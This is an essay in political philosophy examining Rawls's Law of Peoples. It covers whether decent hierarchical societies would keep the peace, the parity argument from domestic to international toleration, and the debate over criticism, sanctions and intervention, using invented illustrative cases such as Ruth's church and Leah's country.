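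Rawls used the hypothesis to explain why the United States helped to overthrow elected governments in Chile, Guatemala and Iran. He blamed monopolistic and oligarchic interests that had influenced the American government without the public's knowledge. He wrote that when a democracy misbehaves, he expected to find failures in its supporting institutions. This risks making the hypothesis too easy to defend, since every actual democracy has such failures. A fairer test, which Rawls did not attempt, would be to compare democracies and see whether those with better supporting institutions use force less often.

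### The record of democracies

Democracies often fight other kinds of states, but Rawls, relying on the political scientist Michael Doyle, wrote that firmly established liberal societies have not fought one another since 1800. He said this peace was as close as anything we know to a simple empirical regularity in relations among societies.

Researchers usually study the question by following pairs of countries from year to year and comparing how often different kinds of pairs go to war. Riker (2009), in *The Democratic Peace is Not Democratic*, describes a 1993 study by Zeev Maoz and Bruce Russett of the period from 1946 to 1986. The study covered only pairs that shared a border or included a major power, and Maoz and Russett counted each pair in each year as one observation. In more than 29,000 observations, they found 32 wars, none between two democracies.

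Because war is rare, the peace between democracies could be due to luck or to some other factor, such as alliances. In *Robustness of Empirical Evidence for the Democratic Peace* (2021), the political scientists Kosuke Imai and James Lo calculated that a hidden factor would have to be 47 times as common among pairs of democracies as among other pairs to account for the whole pattern. By their measure, the link between democracy and peace is at least five times as robust as the link between smoking and lung cancer. This makes a hidden common cause much harder to believe in, but it does not show which feature of democracies keeps the peace, and Rawls's case for decent peoples depends on that.

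Most of the studies behind Rawls's claim counted a country as democratic if it held elections with opposition parties, its parliament was at least as powerful as its executive, and at least 10 percent of adults participated. A country could meet this definition while denying the vote to all women and most men, so peace between such countries cannot have depended on equal citizenship. But they all had opposition parties competing for seats, which a consultation hierarchy may lack.

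Researchers commonly count a conflict as a war only if it takes place between independent states and causes at least 1,000 battle deaths. Covert operations like those Rawls described therefore do not count against the record of peace between democracies, even though a satisfied people would hardly be expected to carry them out.

### Whether decent peoples would keep the peace

Riker notes that the Clinton and George W. Bush administrations both cited the democratic peace as a reason to spread democracy, in connection with places such as Haiti and the Middle East. If only democracies could be trusted to keep the peace, liberal peoples would have a reason to change decent societies, even those that honored human rights. Riker replies that most explanations of the democratic peace do not depend on democracy as such, and he examines five to see which also apply to decent peoples.

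| Explanation | Why democracies do not fight one another | Riker's view of decent peoples |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Their members' needs and their national aims do not require anyone else's loss | It applies |
| Constitutional limits | Legal restrictions and public debate slow down the decision to go to war | It applies, because rulers must consult and follow settled rules |
| Fear of losing office | Leaders who lose wars tend to lose elections | It applies in part |
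| Shared norms | Each side settles disputes at home by compromise and expects the same of the other | Doubtful, because democracies may not see themselves in decent societies |
| Trade | War would cost both sides the benefits of commerce | Likely in practice, but the Law of Peoples does not require trade |

Riker concludes that satisfaction and constitutional limits are enough. In his view, even a world made up only of decent societies could be peaceful.

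His doubts about rulers' fear of losing office deserve more weight than he gives them. He points out that members of a consultation hierarchy hold many opinions about a proposed war, but their representatives pass on only some of these, so rulers may find it easier to claim that the country agrees. A favored group may also choose the rulers, leaving other members little power to remove them. A minister in Kazanistan who wanted a war would have to hear and answer objections, but he would not have to fear the votes of the families whose sons might die in it.

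The weak point on trade is easier to fix. Rawls cited research by John Oneal and Bruce Russett that found that shared democracy, trade, and membership in international organizations each make conflict less likely. He expected membership to follow from the Law of Peoples, and he thought decent peoples would value trade. Trade and membership could therefore make conflict less likely among them even without shared democracy.

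The satisfaction explanation applies less well to decent peoples than Riker suggests. Rawls thinks liberal peoples are satisfied partly because they have no state religion, but a decent people may well have one. Later theologians in Kazanistan could abandon the peaceful interpretation of jihad, and the people best placed to resist them might be the non-Muslims, who cannot hold the highest offices. These minorities may also be less satisfied than the theory requires. Riker answers that members of a decent society see themselves politically as members of groups, so they do not expect equal freedoms. But some surely would expect them, especially if they could see how their fellow believers lived in a neighboring democracy.

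Riker suggests that most modern democracies were once decent societies. His example is eighteenth-century Britain, which had a constitutional government, some political representation and some respect for human rights. But Rawls wrote that England and France fought the Seven Years' War, in the middle of that century, for empire. Britain thus had several of the institutions that Riker counts on and still fought for colonies. Riker could reply that a country with imperial aims was never decent, which is true by Rawls's first criterion. But that criterion makes peaceful aims part of the definition of a decent people, and the definition cannot show whether a society with courts and consultation but no competitive elections would keep those aims.

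Direct evidence is scarce. Förster extended the democratic peace to decent societies and found the idea well founded in theory but weakly supported in fact, because she had identified only three candidates. Maoz and Russett found about one war for every 900 observations, counting each pair of countries once a year. Three countries make three pairs, which yield 30 observations in ten years. Even if these countries were no more peaceful than average, the chance of a war among them in that time would be only about 3 percent, so ten years of peace would be weak evidence that decent societies avoid war with one another.

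Liberal peoples could also threaten peace. Rawls observed that American officials had presented even weak democracies as threats to national security. They could do this more easily with a country that had a state religion and no elections, however peaceful it was. Riker's doubt about shared norms also applies here, since a democracy that does not recognize a decent people's way of settling disputes may misread that people's intentions. Rawls hoped that moral learning would build trust over time. If it did not, peace between liberal and decent peoples might remain only a modus vivendi.

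### Few decent peoples or none

Rawls's phrase "nearly always" allows for exceptions, and their significance depends on what explains them. Suppose 85 of 90 hierarchical regimes torture their opponents and five do not. If the five merely happen to have humane rulers, their members' rights may end when those rulers are replaced. But if they protect rights because officials must answer complaints and rulers obey the courts, they show how a hierarchy can be decent, and the failures of the other 85 are no reason to deny these five equal standing.

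A well-supported explanation of why consultation and courts cannot restrain rulers for long unless voters can also remove them would defeat the case for toleration. Decent peoples would then exist only by chance and for a time, if at all, and Rawls concedes that this would make the case for democracy. An equally well-supported explanation of why rulers who cannot be voted out eventually turn aggressive, whatever their society's doctrine teaches, would be just as damaging.

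If few nondemocracies honor human rights, or few are reliably peaceful, then fewer societies would qualify for toleration. Most of the 92 autocracies might be outlaw states, burdened societies or benevolent absolutisms, but liberal peoples would still owe equal standing to the handful that met Rawls's criteria. The statistics on repression and war support only this weaker conclusion, because they compare whole classes of regimes and do not isolate the institutions Rawls described. They also do not show that those institutions can last. To show that they can, Rawls's defenders would need to find hierarchies that had gone through several changes of ruler and still honored their members' rights and their neighbors' borders.

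## The argument from toleration at home to toleration abroad

Even if a decent society exists and lasts, Rawls has to explain why liberal peoples should accept it as an equal when, by liberal standards, it treats some of its own members unjustly. He starts with toleration at home, where liberal societies already let citizens follow religions that are far from liberal in their internal affairs. He thinks it would be inconsistent to refuse decent societies a similar toleration.

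Imagine a church and a country with the same rules. The church has 5,000 members and is in a liberal society. Only men may be elders. Before any important decision, the elders must hear a women's council and answer its objections, but the elders make the final decision. Each household gives the church a tenth of its income, and the elders decide how to spend the money. Ruth grew up in this church and thinks that women should be elders too.

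The country has five million people, and each household pays a tenth of its income in tax. Only men may hold its highest offices, but its rulers must hear and answer a women's council. It threatens nobody, lets people of other faiths worship freely and honors the human rights on Rawls's list. Nussbaum pointed out that his criteria for decency seem to permit such a ban on women in high office. Leah grew up in this country and thinks the ban is unjust.

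Ruth can leave her church by writing a letter, and the elders cannot force her to give money. Leah can leave her country only by emigrating, and if she stops paying taxes, the government can seize her property or imprison her.

### The parity argument

Rawls put the argument in a few sentences. In steps, it runs as follows:

1. A liberal society must respect its citizens' comprehensive doctrines, including nonliberal ones, so long as citizens pursue them in ways compatible with a reasonable political conception of justice.
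2. A decent society stands to the Law of Peoples as such a doctrine stands to that political conception. It is not liberal inside, but its institutions meet certain standards of right and justice, and it deals fairly with other peoples.
3. Liberals should extend the same toleration to both, because the two cases are alike in the way that matters.
4. Liberal peoples should therefore tolerate decent societies. If they required every society to be liberal, they would fail by their own standard of toleration.

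Rawls did not state the third step, but he needs it to get from the comparison to the conclusion. He openly assumed that some nonliberal ways of ordering society are acceptable. A liberalism that required all societies to be liberal, he wrote, would not show due toleration for other acceptable ways of ordering society, "if such there are, as I assume". The argument therefore depends on decent societies being acceptable, which the second premise has to show.

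Rawls accepted that nonliberal societies fail to treat their members as free and equal, but he rejected the common inference, drawn by some liberals, that these societies are therefore always open to some kind of sanction. Leah's government wrongs her by liberal standards, but he thought nobody could know what other peoples may do about it before working out principles for relations between peoples.

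According to Tan's *International Toleration* (2005), Charles Beitz suspects Rawls of treating the toleration of decent peoples as a fixed point that any theory must accommodate. Beitz considers this a mistake because a theory of justice is supposed to tell us whom to tolerate.

### How decent peoples reach the same principles

If liberal peoples alone had chosen the Law of Peoples, a decent society that followed it might merely be obeying terms others had set. Rawls therefore repeated the second original position with representatives of decent peoples.

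Leah's country is peaceful and has a common good idea of justice, so its representative can accept equal standing among peoples and wants to protect its members' human rights. The representative also cares about the benefits of trade and accepts that peoples should help one another in times of need. Rawls concluded that she would adopt the same eight principles as the liberal representatives, and that the members of decent societies would endorse her choice.

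As Tan explains, liberal peoples make the first of the two agreements among themselves, and this order is meant to show that they did not tailor their principles to suit anyone else. Rawls also extended to peoples a test of reciprocity that he had first used between citizens. A people that proposes a principle must think it reasonable both for itself to propose it and for other peoples to accept it.

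Rawls used the original position twice for liberal societies, first to choose principles for their domestic institutions and then to choose principles for relations between peoples. For decent societies he used it only for the second purpose, because it treats the parties as equals and a decent hierarchical people does not regard its members as equal citizens. A member of a decent society therefore never has a representative who must choose the country's constitution without knowing whether that member is a woman or a man.

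It may seem odd, or even unfair, to give a country an equal place among peoples when it does not treat its own members as equals. Rawls replied that equality can hold between groups as well as individuals when it is appropriate to the case. A government may consult the Catholic and Congregational churches as equals on a policy question, though only the Catholic church is hierarchical. One university may choose its president by consulting recognized groups, another by an election in which undergraduates vote, and some give certain members more votes than others. It can still be right to treat these universities as equals. In the same way, he argued, a people that sincerely holds a nonliberal idea of justice can reasonably ask other peoples to treat it as an equal.

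The examples show that groups can be one another's equals even when their own members are unequal. They are less helpful for deciding when it is appropriate to treat groups as equals, because both churches and both universities operate within a liberal state that protects their members' rights. A student who cannot vote for the university's president can still vote for the government that regulates the university. When officials consult Ruth's elders, she keeps all her rights as a citizen. Leah gets no comparable rights from the peoples that accept her country as an equal.

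### Rights as a condition of entry

Rawls took the agreement of decent peoples to confirm that human rights are not only a liberal concern. Naticchia (1998), in *Human Rights, Liberalism, and Rawls's Law of Peoples*, doubts that such an agreement can justify these rights. To take part, a nonliberal society must have an associationist conception of justice, which treats persons as members of groups with rights and duties. Rawls held that such a conception already includes human rights. If he stipulates this requirement, nothing in the procedure supports it. If he defends it by appealing to human rights, the argument is circular, because the agreement assumes the rights it is meant to justify.

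Suppose a neighbor of Leah's country has the same institutions but persecutes a small sect. Its representative might well vote against a principle of human rights, but Rawls does not let her take part. The others then agree unanimously, but their agreement gives the persecuting government no reason to change its mind. Naticchia concludes that Rawls must either impose liberal values on societies that have not consented to them or admit that he has too little ground to demand human rights everywhere.

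One reply is that human rights first come from the agreement among liberal peoples, who enter it without an associationist conception. This removes the circularity but leaves a liberal principle that binds everyone else, which is the other horn of Naticchia's dilemma. Herr reads the rights as part of a political conception that the international original positions produce, and faces the same dilemma.

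Rawls could concede more than this without much loss, because he did not claim to derive the criteria of decency from anything deeper. He asked only whether the resulting principles are coherent and whether we would affirm them on due reflection. On this reading, the second agreement is a check on whether liberal and decent peoples can live under the same terms, and does not prove that the terms are right.

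Another approach gives the agreement a smaller role. Estlund, in *Liberal Associationism and the Rights of States*, starts from the rights that individuals already have against their own states. The parties who represent peoples decide which violations of these rights are serious enough for a state to lose its protection from outside interference, but they do not create the rights. On this view, a right's status as a human right concerns what the state may claim from other states and does not strengthen the individual's own claim.

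Estlund also considers why a state's representative would agree to limit that state's independence for the sake of individuals. He answers that a state's claim to independence comes from the interests of its members. They want to belong to a state that others will leave alone even when it is somewhat unjust, but not when it violates their most basic rights. Its representative should therefore want no protection for such violations. This reply avoids the circle if people have these rights before any agreement between peoples. Estlund assumes for simplicity that justice gives people the same rights in every society, but adds that an overlap would be enough. Rawls could accept an overlap, since he regarded human rights as part of what both liberal and decent societies secure.

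### Doctrines and political orders

The best-known objection to the second premise is that it compares two different things. Tan points out that a liberal state lets citizens hold nonliberal religious and moral views but does not tolerate challenges to liberal politics. Rawls himself wrote that a comprehensive doctrine is not reasonable if it cannot support a democratic society. He also thought that liberals may sometimes have to contradict a doctrine outright, for example when its followers insist that the salvation of a whole people justifies civil strife.

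A liberal state lets Ruth's church teach that God wants men to lead, and lets it choose its elders accordingly. But the state would have to stop the church if it tried to close public office to women, as Leah's country has done. Tan concludes that Rawls tolerates abroad a nonliberal way of organizing political power that he would not tolerate at home, and that nothing in domestic toleration supports this.

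In an earlier article, *Liberal toleration in Rawls's Law of Peoples*, Tan (1998) argued that the problem lay in political liberalism's own idea of toleration, rather than in how Rawls applied political liberalism to the world. If so, the first premise is in doubt along with the second, and a liberal might have to become less accommodating at home as well as abroad.

*Toleration, Decency and Self-Determination in The Law of Peoples* (Maffettone 2015) considers a strong answer to Tan. The most direct reply is in a 2012 article by Thomas Porter, who argues that the comparison rests on a principle of justification. Liberals owe a justification to nonliberals who are willing to comply, for the right reasons, with fair terms of cooperation. At home, these are people like the elders, who run their church as they see fit but obey the law of a democracy. Peoples like Leah's similarly run their own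 country as they see fit while following the Law of Peoples. Neither group has to be liberal internally, but both comply with the terms that govern their relations with others.

This restores the parallel, since Rawls never meant to compare the church's doctrine with the country's constitution taken by themselves. But the argument then depends heavily on what the terms are. Leah's country complies because the Law of Peoples does not require equal citizenship. If it did, the country would be like a church that wanted to abolish free elections. Under Porter's principle, liberals owe a justification to those who comply with fair terms, but the principle does not settle whether terms that leave out equal citizenship are fair.

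### Whether liberal peoples would ask for more

Pogge thinks liberal peoples would choose more demanding terms. Only liberal representatives take part in the first agreement, and he finds it unclear why they would not add free speech, democratic rights and equal liberty of conscience to Rawls's short list. Decent peoples could not then accept the result and would be excluded for the same reason as outlaw states.

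Tan reports the Rawls scholar Samuel Freeman's answer that each representative cares only about justice in her own society. She wants other governments to be at least decent, because governments that violate human rights at home have often been a danger to their neighbors. But justice in her own society does not depend on whether Leah can hold office. Maffettone adds that every liberal people already protects liberal rights in its own constitution, so there is no clear reason to repeat them in the Law of Peoples.

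Maffettone also argues against restating liberal principles in the Law of Peoples because doing so would turn domestic questions into international ones. If all liberal peoples put the difference principle into the Law of Peoples, and one of them later voted for a different liberal principle of distribution, it could not make that change on its own. The basic liberties are harder to give up, but they too need interpretation. A country that suffers repeated terrorist attacks might restrict political speech that indirectly supports the terrorists, and Maffettone thinks that its own citizens should decide whether to do so, not the Society of Peoples.

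Liberal peoples therefore have reason to keep the list of human rights short whether or not any decent society exists. They tolerate decent peoples because those peoples also accept the terms that liberal peoples had already agreed on among themselves. If this is right, Rawls did not shorten the list as a compromise. Maffettone asks critics to admit that self-determination has to be balanced against individual rights, as he thinks Allen Buchanan's later work does. Maffettone does not claim to have shown that Rawls struck the right balance.

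The argument is strong against a long list of liberal rights but much weaker against a single rule that women may hold any public office. Every liberal people already has such a rule and could not drop it and remain liberal, so an international version would limit its self-government very little. Foreigners might get a say in how to apply the rule, but that loss seems small next to what Leah would gain.

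But her gain does not count in the first agreement, because the parties care only about their own societies. Tan therefore rejects this setup and wants the parties to represent individuals everywhere. He argues that any person has an interest in being free to form, pursue and revise her own idea of a good life. The defense of the short list thus depends on Rawls's earlier decision to have the parties represent peoples.

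### Two questions from Pogge

Pogge (2001), in *Rawls on International Justice*, asks why nonliberals inside a liberal country do not get the accommodation that decent societies get. Suppose the members of Ruth's church move to a remote valley until they make up nine-tenths of its residents, then ask to govern it by the church's rules. A liberal state would refuse, and women in the valley would keep their right to stand for its council. But if the valley were an independent country with decent institutions, liberal peoples would have to treat it as an equal, and the elders might fairly ask why a border makes so much difference.

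Rawls distinguished how peoples treat each other from how they treat their own members, and he could build a reply on this distinction. The power of a liberal state belongs to all its citizens, so if they agreed to the elders' request, they would be lending their own courts and police to an unequal system. They exercise no such power over Leah. This explains why liberals must forbid the valley what they need not forbid a foreign country. The reply supports leaving the country alone, but it gives no reason to grant the country equal standing. Liberal peoples are also involved abroad to some extent. As Tan notes, following Pogge, governments now let whoever rules a country borrow in its name and sell its resources.

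Pogge himself used the comparison between sects and nonliberal regimes in his 1994 article. He argued for a global order that tolerates certain nonliberal regimes, as a liberal society tolerates certain nonliberal sects, while remaining decidedly liberal. Rawls extends toleration to the international case without this liberal framework. Leah's country would correspond more closely to Ruth's church on Pogge's version than on Rawls's, because the global order above it would be committed to Leah as an individual.

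Pogge's other question is why decent societies should reject normative individualism, the view that only the interests of individual human beings count in settling moral questions. Costa (2005), in *Human rights and the global original position argument*, suggests that Rawls thought an appeal to individuals' basic interests was too controversial to win wide agreement among reasonable peoples. This is plausible for normative individualism, since an official in Leah's country may hold that God's will also counts. But such an official also believes that the law serves everyone's good, so he could hardly object if the parties gave that good some weight.

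A better reply is that a right can belong to a group and still rest entirely on the interests of individuals. Estlund distinguishes between whom a political order must be justified to and who holds rights under it. A liberal can hold that the order must be justified only to individuals and still give some rights to families, churches and countries, if individuals have good reason to want this. Estlund finds the same idea in Rawls, who wrote that liberal rights protect "associations, smaller groups, and individuals" from one another.

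Maffettone uses this idea to explain why a liberal people has an interest in self-determination. Citizens in *A Theory of Justice* show no such interest, but Rawls had assumed a society with no neighbors, so they could take their independence for granted. Once there are other countries, citizens plausibly want to go on governing themselves, and their people's right to do so rests on this wish. The explanation fits Ruth's country well but Leah's less well, because Leah has so little part in governing. She may be glad that foreigners do not rule her country and still not think that its independence gives men a right to rule it.

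### Leaving a church and leaving a country

Liberal states can tolerate churches like Ruth's partly because members can leave. Tan doubts that the freedom to leave protects members well enough, but he assumes for the sake of argument that it does and asks whether leaving a country offers the same protection. When Ruth resigns from her church, she is still a citizen and keeps her vote, her access to the courts and her claim to public services. If Leah leaves her country, she has no citizenship in a larger society to rely on. Rawls himself called leaving our country "a grave step", because it means leaving the language and culture in which we have learned to understand our aims.

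Leah may also find no country that will take her, and Rawls's right to emigrate does not solve this problem. Refugee law is unlikely to help, because the 1951 refugee convention covers people with a well-founded fear of persecution, and a decent society persecutes nobody. By giving Leah asylum, a liberal country would imply that her government had treated her unjustly enough to justify her flight, which Tan thinks would be inconsistent with regarding her society as decent. Naticchia argues that a right to emigrate can help make a nonliberal regime legitimate only if people can use it, and that ensuring people everywhere can use it would mean imposing liberal standards.

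Estlund argues that a group can merit toleration even when its members would find it hard to leave. He imagines a family, the Kazans, in which the women do the cooking and cleaning and the parents shout at their three grown children. The children did not choose to join the family, and none of them can easily afford to leave. Yet most of us would object if the town fined the family for how it divides the housework. Estlund calls such membership willing but not voluntary. People were born into the group and would find it hard to leave, but on the whole they cooperate without resentment.

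Estlund then asks what the parties to a domestic original position would want for households. They could let outsiders intervene against any injustice, however small, or they could let households make their own decisions as long as these respect everyone's basic rights. Estlund thinks they might well choose the second, even knowing that they could turn out to be the dissatisfied daughter. Many people identify with their country as strongly as others do with their household, so the parties might choose a similar protection for countries. He claims only that this argument is plausible.

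Some philosophers would explain such protections entirely by the rights of individuals. Thomas Nagel, for example, agrees that others should not interfere with decent societies, but bases this on individuals' rights to associate with one another. Estlund replies with another family example. The father shouts at his daughter Nan, who is 22, for coming home late, and he shouts across the fence at the neighbors' daughter Nell, also 22, for the same reason. The police may warn him about Nell but not about Nan. Nan would welcome their help, so her own rights cannot be the reason they must stay out. Estlund takes this as evidence that the family has a right of its own.

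But the Kazans have very little power over one another. They cannot lock up a daughter who stops cooking or take her wages, and if they tried, the police would come. Now suppose that one church is hard to leave, because its members have no friends or work outside it, but it cannot force anyone to do anything. Another is easy to leave, but it is allowed to imprison members who stay and refuse to pay. Liberal states tolerate churches like the first but could not tolerate the second. The power to coerce therefore seems to matter more than how hard it is to leave, and Leah's government has that power, as every government does.

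### Dissent and oppression

Tan mainly objects that Rawls fails people like Leah. A decent society must allow dissent, but its hierarchy determines how people may express it. Tan imagines women who may question their political position only through male heads of households or religious leaders. Leah is better off because women in her country have their own council, but a government of men still decides whether to act on what it says, and she never consented to this arrangement.

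Leah's lack of consent cannot be the whole objection, because citizens of liberal states do not consent either. Nearly all of them were born there and cannot easily leave. The two governments differ in how they can justify their rule. Ruth's government owes her reasons that she could accept as a free and equal citizen, whatever her religion, whereas Leah's may appeal to a doctrine that she does not share.

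Blain Neufeld and Simon Caney use this to argue that Rawls's idea of a decent society is incoherent. *Political Liberalism* says that a society can remain united around one comprehensive doctrine only by the oppressive use of state power. Decent societies contain religious minorities and dissenters, yet a comprehensive doctrine guides their law. By Rawls's own account, then, these societies must be oppressive, so they cannot be decent.

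Maffettone replies that a state can use its power to curtail difference without using it oppressively. Every state curtails difference to some extent. To call this oppressive, one needs a prior view of how much diversity a state must allow, and that view comes from a conception of justice. In a liberal society the benchmark is the basic liberties, which a government would have to violate to keep all its citizens loyal to one doctrine. Critics who apply the same benchmark to a decent society assume that every society should protect liberal freedoms, which may be true but is what the argument about toleration was supposed to decide.

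Maffettone adds that reasonable pluralism, in Rawls's sense, is a product of free institutions. People will disagree under decent institutions too, and he insists that the government must not simply crush their disagreement. But the disagreement may be less deep, so a shared doctrine needs less force to support it.

Maffettone also rejects the easier defense that decent societies are oppressive but liberal peoples should tolerate them anyway, perhaps for the sake of peace. Rawls's toleration includes respect, and it would be strange to respect a society for its institutions while calling them oppressive. Maffettone places decent societies between liberal and oppressive ones because they fall short of liberal justice but honor human rights, let their members contribute to decisions and accept fair terms with other peoples. He admits that liberals then have two commitments that conflict abroad,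 one to justify their principles to others who comply and one to liberal justice for everyone.

The distinction answers the charge that Rawls is incoherent, which is all that Maffettone set out to do, but it does not settle whether Leah is oppressed. The benchmark for oppression cannot be her own society's doctrine, because any government could then clear itself by citing its beliefs. Rawls's benchmark is human rights together with a decent consultation hierarchy, and his critics' is equal citizenship. Using either one without argument presupposes an answer to the question of whether all societies should be liberal.

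Maffettone's point about the depth of disagreement can support either side. If people in Leah's country agree more because the government limits what they may say, their agreement is poor evidence that the government treats them well. Tan is suspicious of any society in which nobody openly dissents, because it may have stunted the views its members would otherwise have formed. Rawls's requirement that a decent government hear and answer dissent gives some protection against this, but only if people can discuss their objections among themselves before bringing them to the council.

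### The premise that bears the most weight

The argument depends mostly on the comparison in its second premise. Most liberals accept that citizens may follow nonliberal religions, even if Tan doubts that Rawls drew the limits in the right place. The agreement of decent peoples adds little independent support, because Rawls described these peoples so that they would agree. Porter's reading makes the comparison consistent, but it works only if the Law of Peoples already sets the right terms for a government that can exclude some members of society from office and force them to obey. No church in a liberal society has both powers, so toleration at home offers no precedent for tolerating a government that does.

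The case for those terms therefore needs another basis, and the best one Rawls's defenders have offered is the value of self-determination. It gives liberal peoples a good reason to let Leah's country govern itself. Rawls also wanted them to recognize that country as an equal member in good standing, and for this he relied most on the importance of mutual respect among peoples.

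## Respect, criticism and sanctions

Rawls thought that liberal peoples who refused to recognize a decent people would deny it "a due measure of respect". The refusal could wound the self-respect of the people and its individual members, leaving them bitter and resentful. Liberal peoples, in turn, might come to feel contempt for them. Liberals need strong reasons to accept the injustice that remains in decent societies, and Rawls wrote that the most important is mutual respect among peoples.

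This argument concerns how peoples regard one another, so it does not depend on comparing a country with a church. Rawls treated these relations as part of the basic structure of international society. He replied that liberals who think the world would be better if every society were liberal overlook the damage that contempt and resentment would do.

### Owing respect and encouraging reform

Rawls makes both a moral and a causal argument for toleration. He claims that liberal peoples owe decent peoples respect, and that this respect makes decent peoples more likely to reform themselves.

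Rawls supported the moral claim by pointing to the institutions of decent peoples, which give liberals no grounds to accuse them of violating human rights or ignoring dissent. Hurt feelings alone would not support it, since the rulers of an outlaw state may resent criticism just as much. When Rawls discussed differences in wealth, he gave weight to a people's feelings of inferiority only if those feelings were justified. He therefore has to show that a country like Leah's, where only men may hold the highest offices, has a right to equal standing despite that rule. Its members may also disagree about what counts as respecting them. Leah thinks the rule is unjust, and she could feel slighted when foreign governments declare her country a member in good standing.

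The claim that respect encourages reform needs empirical evidence. Rawls thought liberals should be confident enough to expect that a respected people would in time see the advantages of liberal institutions, and he added that withholding respect might stifle reform. A test would compare nearly decent societies that other governments recognized unconditionally with similar ones that faced criticism or conditions, to see which reformed more. It would have to allow for governments' tendency to recognize countries that are already reforming. Rawls offered no such evidence. In his own example, Kazanistan's reforms for women came from dissent at home, and foreign respect played no part.

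Recent writers doubt a related expectation, that friendly engagement liberalizes authoritarian regimes. Kroncke (2025), in *Legal Complicity in an Age of Resurgent Authoritarianism*, examines American lawyers who worked with China after 1978, often in the belief that law would transform the country, but authoritarian rule persisted. The Democracy Paradox podcast episode *Alexander Cooley and Alexander Dukalskis Fear Autocracies Are Hijacking the International Order* (2026) describes how most people long expected engagement to make autocracies more democratic, and few considered whether it might make democracies serve illiberal purposes. These disappointments are a reason for caution, but they do not directly test Rawls's claim, because he was writing about societies that already answer their critics, and because legal or commercial ties differ from recognition.

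Pattison (2025), in *The ethics of responding to democratic backsliding abroad*, warns that a strong response to a democracy in decline may push it closer to authoritarian powers. This gives some support to Rawls's fear of alienating other peoples, although a declining democracy differs from a society that has never been liberal.

If liberal peoples owe a decent people respect, they owe it even if that people never becomes liberal. But Rawls defended respect partly on the ground that it encourages reform. He wrote that the political climate among peoples, and its merits in encouraging liberal reform, override the lack of liberal justice in decent societies. Evidence that recognition entrenched inequality would therefore weaken his argument, but it would not refute the claim that liberal peoples owe decent peoples respect.

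### From criticism to force

Liberal peoples have many options between silence and war. Rawls allowed them few of these against a decent people and nearly all of them against an outlaw state.

| Policy | Toward a decent people | Toward an outlaw state |
|---|---|---|
| Private criticism | Yes, and private persons may raise money for liberal reform | Yes |
| Official criticism | Yes, on the most natural reading, but without diplomatic sanctions | Yes, including public exposure of its abuses |
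| Government subsidies for reform | No | Not discussed, but governments may withhold assistance |
| Trade or membership in return for reform | No, by implication | Yes, they may exclude it from beneficial cooperation |
| Economic sanctions | No | Yes |
| Military force | No | Yes, in self-defense or in grave cases of human rights violations |

Official criticism is the least clear case. Tan reads Rawls as letting private citizens criticize decent peoples while denying liberal peoples any principled basis for doing so. But Rawls wrote that raising critical objections is "the right of liberal peoples" and is consistent with the liberty and integrity of decent societies. He also ruled out diplomatic sanctions meant to make a people change. A foreign minister could presumably call the rule against women in high office unjust, but could not withdraw an ambassador to get it repealed.

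Rawls thought that an organization like the United Nations should not offer its members incentives to become more liberal, because this would cause serious conflict among them. A decent people could itself request a loan for liberal reforms from a body like the International Monetary Fund, which should treat it like any other loan, since giving it priority might divide liberal and decent peoples. He also thought it unreasonable for a liberal government to subsidize liberal reform abroad, since its foreign policy should not even appear coercive. He did not discuss trade agreements that require liberal reform, but his reasons seem to rule them out too.

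Rawls objected to conditions that require a people to become liberal, but he accepted some others. For example, well-ordered peoples assisting a burdened society may require it to consult women through majority-women bodies, if this is needed to prevent violations of women's human rights. Rawls did not think this improperly undermined the society's religion or culture, because all decent peoples accept those rights.

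Jenkins (2005), in *Being Liberal Abroad*, finds a theory of political change behind these restrictions. Even if a wholly liberal world would be better, that does not settle how one may rightly bring it about. She connects Rawls's strong aversion to political coercion with his wish that people live under principles they could themselves endorse. Jenkins defends his case for toleration but is uneasy that he ruled out every means of pressing decent peoples toward liberalism. The worry is reasonable, since a development grant that a government can easily refuse is far less coercive than a trade embargo.

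### Intervention against outlaw states

The long-run aim of well-ordered peoples is to bring outlaw states to honor the Law of Peoples. They may begin by exposing these states' abuses in a common forum, since even outlaw regimes are not wholly indifferent to criticism. Rawls doubted that criticism would be effective by itself and thought it might need to be backed by firmly denying these states economic assistance or excluding them from beneficial cooperation. He left the choice among these measures largely to political judgment about their consequences.

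Rawls's usual reason for not tolerating outlaw states is that they are aggressive and dangerous, so everyone is safer if they change. This does not cover a state that oppresses its own members but threatens nobody else. For that case, he imagined a developed society, resembling the Aztecs, that is harmless to its law-abiding neighbors but keeps its lower class as slaves and uses some of them for human sacrifice. If the society wants trade, other peoples should first try to persuade it that it cannot join a system of cooperation while it violates human rights. If persuasion fails, they may impose sanctions. If the society ignores the sanctions too and the violations are egregious, Rawls held that forceful intervention would be acceptable and called for.

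In this example, the victims' rights justify intervention even though no other country is threatened. Rawls therefore limits respect for peoples according to how they treat individuals. Cosmopolitans accept such a limit but would make it stricter, so that a society without equal citizenship could not be a member in good standing.

### Judging without intervening

In Tan's cosmopolitan view, liberal peoples should judge a decent society unjust and deny it full standing, but this judgment does not justify attacking it. He takes this distinction between judging and attacking from the political philosopher Will Kymlicka. A war needs further justification, including proper authority, a reasonable chance of success and the failure of other means, and its harm must be proportionate to the wrong. Tan expects that few wars for liberal rights, as opposed to the most basic human rights, could be proportionate.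 He adds that outside military action can anger local people and strengthen the opponents of reform.

Suppose Leah's country applies to join a trading bloc of liberal countries, and the bloc tells it to open its highest offices to women first. The government refuses, so the bloc rejects the application. The country keeps its seat in the United Nations, where Tan thinks all states must be able to talk to one another, and no one threatens its borders. Tan would approve of the bloc's decision. He cites as a precedent the European Union, which makes membership conditional on liberal democratic reform. He also favors negotiation, cultural and educational exchange, trade incentives and, in appropriate conditions, trade disincentives. He thinks withholding recognition would both affirm what justice requires and give a decent people an incentive to change.

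Tan's position removes one of the most intuitive reasons for Rawls's toleration, the fear that liberals who condemn a peaceful society will eventually invade it. Some danger of invasion always remains, but Tan points out that institutions can reduce it, for example by requiring many countries to authorize any intervention.

The position is sometimes harsher than the word "judging" suggests. Tan says that other peoples need not treat an illegitimate government as its people's proper representative. Following Pogge, he also suggests that they need not recognize an authoritarian regime's right to borrow abroad or sell its country's resources. If Leah's government depended on oil exports, buyers who refused to recognize its right to sell the oil could do as much damage as an economic embargo. To justify that damage, liberal peoples would need more than the judgment that her society is unjust.

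### What full recognition adds

Rawls can still object that Tan's alternative gives a decent people inferior standing even when it obeys every rule between peoples. Its neighbors would expect it to keep treaties, refrain from war and honor human rights, yet deny it the equality that made those terms acceptable. Its government might keep complying only because the liberal countries were stronger. Recognizing it as an equal gives it a better reason to comply, because the terms are also its own. This objection does not depend on whether recognition leads to reform.

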